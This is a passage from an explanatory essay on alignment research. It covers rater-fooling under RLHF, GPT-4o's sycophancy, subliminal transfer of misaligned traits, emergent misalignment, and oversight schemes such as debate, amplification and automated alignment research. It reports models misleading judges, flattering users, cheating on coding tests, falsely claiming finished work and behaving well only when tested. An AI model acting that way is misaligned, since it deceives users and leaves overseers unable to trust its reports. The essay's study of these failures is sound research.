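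The standard example is a simulated robot described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a summary of the 2017 work. The robot was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from video. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. It could learn this without understanding cameras or people. Some of its random movements happened to look like a grasp, people approved of them, and training made them more frequent.

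The first part of the argument, that a good enough reward model will learn the errors its raters share, is well supported. The rest assumes that the reward is maximised perfectly. Real training stops early and penalises large changes, and moderate optimisation made the summaries better by the raters' own standards. The penalty would also discourage threatening or bribing a rater, because that would be very different from what an assistant normally writes. But it does little against flattery, because flattery is common in the text the model started from.

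Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether language models under ordinary training learn to fool human judges, as the robot hand did. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models in turn, one based on people's general preferences between chatbots and the other on their judgements of this task. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, which resembled how the raters checked code. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

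The table shows how often they accepted an answer that was in fact wrong.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. In the second row, the raters' verdicts were wrong 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options. The raters hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

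The trained models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue consistently for one answer instead of drifting between two. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a rater wrote. These were small models by today's standards, and raters with more time would have caught more. The experiment also shows no attempt to take control of the ratings. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and developers who ran their usual check, asking people whether the answers had improved, would have concluded that training was working.

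### Whether better ratings would be enough

One reply to Yudkowsky is that if an error is regular enough for a model to learn, a developer can also find and remove it. For example, OpenAI dealt with the robot hand problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the same raters to see where the hand was.

Raters can improve too. In the 2019 project before the summarisation work, raters rewarded something different from what the researchers wanted. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and sent them regular feedback. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other. Other models can also help raters check an answer. None of this removes mistakes that the raters and researchers share.

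Giving people more time to judge may not help much. The task-specific judgements in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from people who had no time limit, and the model trained on them was about as misleading as the other one. Models trained on the correct answers got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the problem was the score, not reinforcement learning itself. However, this fix requires knowing the correct answers.

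Correcting a known bias can also shift the optimisation onto another bias. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that methods that train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model over-optimise in much the same way as methods that use one. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Mixing several signals is more promising, as long as their errors are unrelated. In the earlier example, averaging two scores with independent errors halves the error variance from 36 to 18 and raises the real share of the score from 64% to 78%. If human judges share a taste for reassurance, adding a signal that penalises empty reassurance would help more than adding another judge who rewards it.

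### Flattery in a released product

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, showed how much the mixture matters. Soon after the update's release on 25 April 2025, users noticed that the model praised poor ideas and encouraged rash decisions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

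In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That supports the reply to Yudkowsky, because the original mixture had worked better and OpenAI could go back to it. But the safeguards before release failed as Wen and colleagues' experiment would predict. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI released the model even though a few expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

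Measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on what they count. *SycEval* (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and found that they changed their answers in 58% of cases. In three-quarters of those cases, the model corrected a wrong answer. More worryingly, the models abandoned a correct answer in about 15% of all cases.

Personal advice has no answer key, so Myra Cheng and colleagues compared models with people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the human answers came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge each other's quarrels. Strangers on the internet are harsher than most friends, which may explain part of the gap. The results of the experiments with more than 2,400 participants are harder to dismiss.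 People who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends.

They also rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more inclined to use that model again. Training on those ratings would produce more flattery. If the same people gave their ratings a month later, when they knew whether the friendship had survived, they would probably favor different advice. Some of them would still blame the friend, though, and the later ratings would be far harder to collect than a click.

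## Learning from a misaligned model

When a rater rewards flattery, anyone can see the resulting fault in the answers, but a model can pass on a fault through text in which nobody could find it. Suppose a developer suspects that an older model is misaligned but wants to train a new model on its math solutions. Even if she keeps only correct solutions with nothing objectionable in them, the new model could be misaligned. Whether it is depends partly on factors other than the text.

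### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. They gave one copy of a model a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that told it to love owls, then had this teacher continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers in the right format. Then they fine-tuned a second copy on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

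Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport. The resulting teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Fresh copies of the original then learned from these teachers, either on harmless prompts from 29 subject areas or on maths problems. For the subject-area prompts, another model removed any teacher answers that seemed misaligned.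 The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers.

| What the student learned from | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's text and its probabilities for every token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The figures for general prompts may overstate the hidden transfer, because slightly bad advice could have passed the filter. Maths solutions leave much less room for bad advice, but students trained on them still became about four times as likely to misbehave as the original model.

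In another test, the students matched the teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions that come with the maths problems. The teacher had written none of this text, yet the students gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. An aligned teacher also restored a misaligned student's good behaviour, even when the text the teacher scored was the bad advice that had made the student misaligned. So when a student learns from a teacher's probabilities, a developer who inspects the text can infer little about what the student will learn.

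### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that in a simple case some transfer is almost unavoidable. Suppose the student starts with the weights $\theta$ and the teacher has the slightly different weights $\theta + \delta$. On any input, their outputs differ by roughly $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\Delta = \eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Then

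$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So whatever the input is about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever the two respond differently to that input.

For example, suppose raising one weight strengthens a model's preference for owls and also, by accident, makes it slightly more likely to write the number 7. A teacher with that weight raised writes more 7s than usual. A student with the same starting weights can match the teacher's output by raising the same weight, which also strengthens the student's preference for owls. In a different model, the weight that affects 7s may have no effect on the preference for owls.

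The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes many steps, usually on sampled text. The theorem also doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass. It does fit the finding that subliminal learning works mainly between copies of the same model. Andrew Draganov and colleagues reported transfer between different models when the prompts covered many subjects, but Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, point out that hints of the trait remained in that data after filtering, so some of the transfer may have been ordinary learning from content.

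### What the student picks up

Adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to a model's internal activations can shift its behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns such a vector.

They measured the average shift that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. When they instead dropped the system prompt and added the shift as a steering vector, students did acquire the preference. Training moved the students' activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that movement removed more than half of the preference.

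On this account, steering a model towards cats also has small side effects on the numbers it generates, and these differ from model to model. A filter removes references to cats but leaves the side effects. The student reproduces them by learning the steering vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. This would also explain why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues found four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) that steering could not make Qwen2.5-7B prefer, and students didn't learn to prefer them either. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) made transfer more consistent by training a steering vector for the purpose and applying it to the teacher.

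*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found the same pattern only when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector. When the preference came from a system prompt, students acquired it at least as well, but their activations showed no sign of the vector. The two teams used different models and measured their vectors differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers and failed, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that students learn a single vector.

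They also tested whether the link between animals and numbers comes from their meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student should weaken the transfer. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the links are mostly accidental products of the weights, and that people couldn't find them by thinking about what the animals and numbers mean.

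The student may not acquire exactly the trait the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 favourite cities, colours or animals, then measured how much each of the 30 answers gained in probability in the student. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of green more than that of emerald. Some other answer gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 cases, which is still below the 97% expected by chance. Related answers tended to rise together, so a developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact fault may miss a similar one.

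### What the LoRA result takes back

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer first rose and then fell as they increased the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the transfer disappeared. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three models.

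The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student of a wolf-loving teacher was trained under the default prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. It chose wolves 50.4% of the time when tested under the same prompt, but only 12.9% of the time under an empty one. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt for both training and testing raised the highest rate to 75.8%.

These results show that a student doesn't reliably acquire its teacher's traits, even when the two have the same starting weights. In open models, at least for harmless preferences, transfer depends on training settings that have nothing to do with the trait. But Nief and colleagues also found transfer for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had. Many developers use LoRA, so an effect confined to it would still matter in practice. The most consistent results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method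 is secret. Nief and colleagues didn't test misalignment. Askin and colleagues did, but they also used LoRA, so it remains unclear whether hidden misalignment would transfer under full fine-tuning.

"Artifact" may also be too strong a word. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, studied models that showed no subliminal learning under the usual LoRA training. Some of these models acquired the trait when they trained only the table that turns tokens into activations. Adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training also helped the trait transfer. The data therefore contained information about the trait that the students hadn't learned under the usual training. A developer can't conclude that a dataset is clean just because one student didn't acquire a trait from it.

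### Filtering the text and finding the trait

Because lists of numbers are unusual training data, Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model rejected any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a neutral teacher. The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The preference still rose by 18.1 points. A second check found that only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases softened or reversed the insult.

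The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and paraphrasing doesn't require the teacher to express an opinion. Still, if text that insults dolphins can make a student fond of them, we can't rely on a filter that checks meaning to stop a hidden trait.

Hu and colleagues instead use the original model to look for the trait, by searching for the system prompt that would make that model most likely to produce the data. In theory, the teacher's own prompt fits the data best. In 18 of 20 runs, the search produced a prompt that named the right animal. GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to study examples of the data and propose prompts, never named the animal in 20 runs. The search was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from steering.

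Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. They fine-tune the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, such as lists of names, solutions to maths problems and news summaries. Each dataset calls on different skills, so the changes that serve those skills vary a lot. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should add about the same change every time. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

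$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ is the covariance of the changes across datasets. If the changes don't overlap, this divides each average by its variance. A skill with an average change of 5 and a variance of 10 gets a weight of 0.5, while a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets 100.

Removing this direction from a student also removed its preference for a particular animal, with almost no loss of performance on the task. Amplifying the direction made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait without knowing what to look for.

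Egan and colleagues tested this on one model, with animal preferences set by the same system prompt on every task. They argue that a trait that passes unevenly to the student is less of a threat, because the student won't show it reliably. This argument is reassuring for a general tendency to flatter, but less so for a model that misbehaves only when it has the chance to take control of a server. They have not tried the method on traits that appear only under certain conditions.

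### When narrow bad examples spread

The misaligned teachers in these experiments came from emergent misalignment, a different effect that depends on visible faults in the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AIs should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

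One explanation is that training produces a general change more easily than a narrow one. A model that already represents many characters can fit the insecure code by acting as a malicious character, without learning a special rule about code.

Askin and colleagues measured how far the effect spreads by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Models trained on bad examples of one task in one subject usually did the same task badly in the other subjects. The misbehaviour spread less readily between tasks, though it spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling someone what to do. A developer who trains on medical advice and tests only medical summaries could therefore miss much of the misbehaviour.

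The amount of bad data needed to cause broad misalignment varies. Betley and colleagues found a much weaker effect with 500 examples than with 6,000. In later experiments at OpenAI, broad misalignment appeared once the share of bad fine-tuning examples reached a level between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. Reversing the misalignment took less data, and about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code. Askin and colleagues likewise found that training on good examples of almost any single task in one subject brought misalignment close to zero everywhere.

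That doesn't show that good behaviour spreads as easily as bad, because these models had extensive safety training before researchers made them misaligned, and the good examples may only have restored its effects. A fairer test is whether narrow good data improves a model that nobody has made misaligned. In one small experiment, researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 careful answers about bioethics. Its alignment score on environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, partly because it answered the questions more directly. Training on about 600 examples had produced no improvement. OpenAI reported wider, more impressive gains from training on beneficial traits, but that training covered a broad range of situations.

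### Copies that come out cleaner

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to try to remove a dangerous skill from a trained model. Usually the model stops showing the skill but keeps much of the underlying ability, so a little further training brings the skill back. In 2025, Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues used a model that had undergone unlearning to teach a student model that started from random weights. The student learned what the teacher still did but little of the suppressed skill, which was then much harder to bring back.

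The starting weights mattered here too. When a student instead started from the original model and learned to match a teacher that had never had the skill, it seemed equally free of the skill but regained it quickly. Because training from random weights takes a lot of computing power, the researchers also tried partly overwriting the unlearned model's weights with noise before distilling into it. On language and arithmetic tasks, this made the skill about as hard to recover as if the model had never seen it in training. The method used 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to retrain from scratch.

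These experiments removed skills such as multiplication rather than motives. A bad habit that the teacher no longer shows would probably also not pass to the student. The outcome is less clear if the teacher behaves well only because it expects a test. Its student would see only good behaviour, and might learn to behave well in general or only on prompts that look like tests.

A second method, inoculation prompting, leaves the bad examples in the data and changes the prompt. Betley and colleagues had already seen a sign that this could work. When the user in training asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. Daniel Tan and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 by training a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered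 ordinary prompts in capitals but mostly in English.

The training loss may explain this. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% under an ordinary prompt, the loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, and training changes the weights considerably to reduce it. If the prompt asks for Spanish and the probability is already 99%, the loss is about 0.01, so training barely changes the weights. The loss on the capitals is still high in that case, so the model learns them.

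Anthropic tried the method on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. A line in the training prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. Filtering the cheating out of the data worked less well; Askin and colleagues note that misalignment remained.

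Egan and colleagues point out that inoculation prompting requires the developer to know what the fault is. She can write a prompt that asks for insecure code, for example, but if neither she nor her raters realise that they mistake a confident tone for honesty, nobody will think to ask for a misleadingly confident tone.

### Which conditions decide

The developer with the suspect mathematics model would do best to train a student from a different starting model. The accidental links between the teacher's traits and its choice of words would then mostly have no effect on the student, so she could concentrate on the visible content of the solutions. If she has to use the same starting model, maths problems are safer than open-ended advice. She should test the student under the system prompt she trained it with, since a hidden trait may not show under another. Collecting more solutions from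 the same teacher won't dilute the trait, because the trait biases every example in the same direction, even when the solution is correct.

In this respect, people are a safer source than models related to the student. They share no weights with it, so there is no reason to expect innocent human sentences to carry hidden traits in this way. Human faults can reach the student only through what people write and how they judge, and there the greater danger is emergent misalignment. That danger depends largely on whether the context gives the model another explanation for the bad behaviour. A swindler's email in the pretraining text comes with signs that a swindler wrote it, which may work a little like an inoculation prompt. A contractor's approval of a dishonest answer has no such signs, so it teaches the model that the assistant behaves this way. A few thousand mistaken approvals could therefore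 do more harm than a much larger number of dishonest emails.

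## Using each improved model to help train the next

A model that isn't fully aligned can still help train its successor. It could help people judge difficult answers or find faults in the training data, and the successor could do the same for the model after it. If each round removed more error than it added, a flawed source would only have to be good enough for the first round.

### Dividing a question among copies

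Some answers are too complicated for any one person to judge, so Paul Christiano proposed judging them by combining smaller judgements. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the researcher Beth Barnes described the ideal behind his method as the answer a person would give if she could ask copies of herself sub-questions, and those copies could ask further copies, and so on.

Nobody can copy a person, so a model stands in for the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification as a procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model. The developer then trains a new model to imitate the answers of the person and model together, which is the distillation step. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, writes the cycle roughly as

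$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distil}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

where $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds.

Suppose a woman has to decide whether a long lease is fair to the tenant. She asks ten copies of the model one smaller question each, such as what the repairs clause means or whether local law allows it. If she spends an hour on the lease and each copy's answer is as good as an hour of her own work, her verdict draws on eleven hours of work. A model that learned to give such verdicts directly could answer her questions in the next round, where her verdict would draw on 111 hours. Her judgement should improve because she has more work to draw on and because each question is easier than the whole decision.

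That assumes the small answers are right. If each copy is wrong 2% of the time and she needs all ten answers to be right, her verdict is wrong 18% of the time. If a model trained on those verdicts then supplies the small answers in the next round, 87% of the new verdicts will be wrong. She could instead ask each question three times and take the majority answer. If the copies' mistakes are independent, only 1.2% of her verdicts are then wrong, and 0.4% in the next round. But if every copy misreads the repairs clause in the same way, the majority answer will be wrong too.

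*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reports that the method learned complex behaviours efficiently in algorithmic tasks. OpenAI explained that a human training signal would have brought complications, so an algorithm supplied the signal and no person took part. The experiments show that a training signal can be built from answers to easier problems. They are weak evidence about leases, because the question of whether a lease is fair may not divide into parts that someone can judge separately.

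### Setting two models against each other

In debate, two models defend different answers to a question, and a person who reads the exchange decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One model recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska model has no further reply, so the Bali model wins.

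The traveller didn't need to know anything about passports, because each model had an incentive to look for the flaw in the other's case and she only had to judge the point on which they ended up disagreeing. If both models can predict well how a debate would go, the debate they hold is also evidence about the arguments they didn't make.

Irving and Askell hope that the most convincing argument will usually be the true one, but they describe debate as an amplifier that could make a judge's verdicts better or worse. A judge who drops a bias once somebody points it out would reach better verdicts than she could alone, but one who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would reward whichever model confirmed them most skilfully. They suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and makes those below it worse, though they call this only an intuition.

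Debate has worked fairly well in experiments where the answer can be checked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. However, the debaters could quote the story, and software verified the quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that debate helped model judges who lacked a text the debaters had. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate was not reliably better than letting the judge answer alone. Most disputes about values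 are like this, because the debaters have no text to quote that the judge hasn't seen.

### Criticising a draft against written principles

Anthropic's version needs only one model and a list of principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues had a model answer harmful requests. They showed it a principle, asked it to explain how its answer fell short, and had it rewrite the answer to fix the problem. They fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in training the reward model, though people still rated helpfulness.

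The judgement should improve here because people put their effort into a page of principles, which they can debate and revise, instead of tens of thousands of quick ratings. The model also only has to recognise a fault in a finished draft, which is often easier than avoiding it while writing. Anthropic's later experiment with advice about ethical dilemmas fits this explanation, since the advice did not help much until Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten it using the constitution.

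Criticism from a model can help people too. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people noticed about 50% more flaws in a summary when they could read a model's critiques of it. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't put into words.

A written principle still depends on how the model applying it interprets it. If the model learned from people that confidence is a sign of honesty, then when it is asked as a critic to "choose the more honest answer", it would approve a confident tone every time, and its approval would seem justified because everyone accepts the principle.

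### When errors shrink from round to round

A toy model makes it easier to see what all three methods depend on. It is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let $e_n$ be the share of important judgements that the model gets wrong after $n$ rounds, and suppose that

$$e_{n+1} = a\,e_n + b$$

Here $a$ is how much of the old error carries over and $b$ is the error that each round adds. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.05$ and a starting error of 0.4, the error falls to 0.25, then 0.175, and approaches $b/(1-a) = 0.1$. If $a$ is 1.2 instead, the error rises to 0.53 and then 0.69. The error can also rise when $a$ is below 1. With $a = 0.9$, it climbs slowly from 0.4 towards 0.5.

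The error would fall through exactly the same values if 0.1 of it came from mistakes that people and models share, which no round removes, and the rest started at 0.3 and halved each round.

| Rounds completed | Actual error | Error measured against human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.1375 | 0.0375 |

A developer who relies on human judgement sees only the last column, which approaches zero. After the third round, she would think the model was almost perfect, although nearly one in seven of its judgements would still be wrong.

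### The basin of attraction

The most optimistic claim about this process is that an AI close enough to being aligned would help to make itself fully aligned. Christiano made this claim in *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an AI corrigible if, broadly, it helps people to stay in control of it, stay informed about it and correct its mistakes. He argues that a corrigible agent would build successors that share its overseer's preferences, whereas most agents would build successors that share their own, including any faults in them. Even if a corrigible agent understands its overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that she wants it to understand them better. Many slightly different starting points would therefore lead to the same good outcome, and Christiano calls the region containing them a basin of attraction.

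In terms of the toy model, $a$ depends on how good the model already is. If $a$ were 0.5 for errors below 0.5 and 1.2 for errors above 0.5, a model that started with an error of 0.4 would improve, and one that started at 0.6 would get worse.

Christiano thinks the basin is wide because corrigibility takes little knowledge of human values. A system can predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them, without knowing much else about them. He grants that this learned habit could still fail in unfamiliar situations, and he calls his argument informal. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats amplification and the hope for agents that do only what their supervisors would approve of as separate foundations of his work. Someone can therefore doubt that questions divide neatly into smaller ones and still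 find the basin plausible.

In *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, Roger Dearnaley extends the claim from corrigibility to good intentions generally. He argues that a capable AI with roughly the right goals could conclude, on its own or through human persuasion, that it ought to keep learning what its creators value. It must also be willing to change its own goals in response. He accepts that self-interest sets a limit. An AI that cared mostly about people might agree that its slight selfishness was a fault and let them remove it, but one that had absorbed more selfishness from human text might refuse, much as an enslaved person would rebel.

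An AI's willingness to correct a fault doesn't help it find the fault. If its training data contained a systematic error, the AI is worse placed than most to notice it, because it would check itself against the same data. Critics of Dearnaley's proposal make this point and add that asking several copies won't help if they all learned from that data. Human text also includes criticism of human errors, which can help an AI find some of them, but not an error that nobody has yet written about.

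In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Wei Dai objects that Christiano has moved the difficulty from the AI to its overseer, whose own preferences may be distorted. She might give too much weight to a fashionable ideology, or prefer advisers who agree with her. An AI that adopts her preferences improves only by her standards. For both to end up with good values, there must be a basin around human values as well, and if there is one, corrigibility loses much of its advantage over teaching an AI those values directly. One reply to Dai was that a system which looks for mistakes in its own reasoning might remove them faster than it adds new ones, because people are less likely to be wrong about how to think carefully than about particular values. That may be true, but it amounts to the claim that $a$ is below 1, which is the point in dispute.

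Dai has also argued that alignment could get in the way of philosophical competence. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a good alignment researcher should be uncertain about it. An AI that shared this uncertainty would have to accept that doing what people want may sometimes be wrong. Training that rewards loyalty could teach it to avoid or hide such thoughts, making it a poor guide to the subject on which people most needed help. One possible answer is to have one system study philosophy without acting on its conclusions, while others follow instructions. People would still have to decide which of the first system's conclusions to accept.

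### Letting AI do the alignment research

Several AI companies plan to go further and have models do much of the research on aligning their successors. Yudkowsky objects with a hypothetical essay contest. In it, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, offers a prize for explaining what it gets wrong, and its judges always choose someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they thought. He asks how anyone could use those verdicts to train an AI that understands the risk better than the judges do. More contests would only teach the AI to reassure them more effectively.

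In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues more broadly that people are bad at buying expertise they lack. His uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track his customers and got a slow, buggy one. The uncle could see that the app was bad, but he couldn't have picked out a competent developer beforehand. Jonathan Paulson objected that Tim Cook couldn't design an iPhone either, yet Apple makes good phones. Wentworth replied that hiring experts mostly works where the product is standardised and other experts can spot bad work, as doctors can with each other's treatments. He doesn't think outsourcing alignment research to AI is certain to fail, and he expects people to be able to delegate more of it as they understand alignment better.

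The iPhone example works because anyone can check whether a phone makes calls. Alignment has no equally simple check, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested can pass the same tests as one that always behaves well.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the most detailed version of the worry. It assumes that the AIs doing the research are not trying to sabotage anything, and argues that the plan could still fail without anyone noticing. Much alignment research consists of judgements that have no clear criteria and that people get systematically wrong, such as how much a test on a small model reveals about a large one. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' belief in an ether that carried light, but a mistaken assurance that a powerful AI is safe might lead to its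 release before anyone discovered the mistake.

They expect errors made by AIs doing research to be harder to catch than those made by human researchers. Training an AI to win reviewers' approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and some of these will be errors no person would think to look for. For example, an AI might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could read the name and recognise that it is being tested.

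Even correct studies can mislead when combined. Suppose ten studies each indicate that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. That chance rises to 10% if all ten rest on the same assumption and the assumption has a 10% chance of being false. AI researchers that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate or amplification solves this, because both methods break a claim into parts and lack a good way to recombine them when their errors are related.

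### Whether truthful habits carry over

Joshua Clymer replies that people don't have to know the right answers to train an AI that finds them. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he suggests scoring how an AI reasons, for instance whether it changes its mind when the evidence changes. He recommends using questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. Developers could also exclude everything after 2020 from the training data and test whether the AI predicts later events or rediscovers later results. Clymer argues that if the AI reasons as well as the best people and is about as honest in reporting what it finds, its conclusions after long study should be at least as good as theirs would have been.

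Clymer accepts that this fails if the AI is seriously misaligned from the start. As long as people could check its answers, an AI that aims to seem reasonable would get the same scores as one that seeks the truth, but once they couldn't, it would tell them what they wanted to hear. He thinks developers must rule out serious initial misalignment separately, and that AIs could then watch one another for signs of becoming misaligned.

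Bowkis and colleagues answer that nobody can confirm a habit has carried over to a task without some way of judging the task. Models write well after training, but people can judge writing, so their good writing isn't evidence of how they do on work people can't judge. An AI may also be able to tell which questions its graders can check. Even on checkable work, the record is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But OpenAI's training on beneficial traits improved behaviour in fields the training hadn't covered, so some good habits do spread.

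A proposal by Bowkis and colleagues would help settle the matter. With help from AI, non-experts would supervise tasks that only experts can judge, and experts would then grade the results. If reports remained honest on the points the non-experts couldn't check, Clymer's argument would be much stronger, at least for subjects that have experts.

### What automated researchers achieved in August 2026

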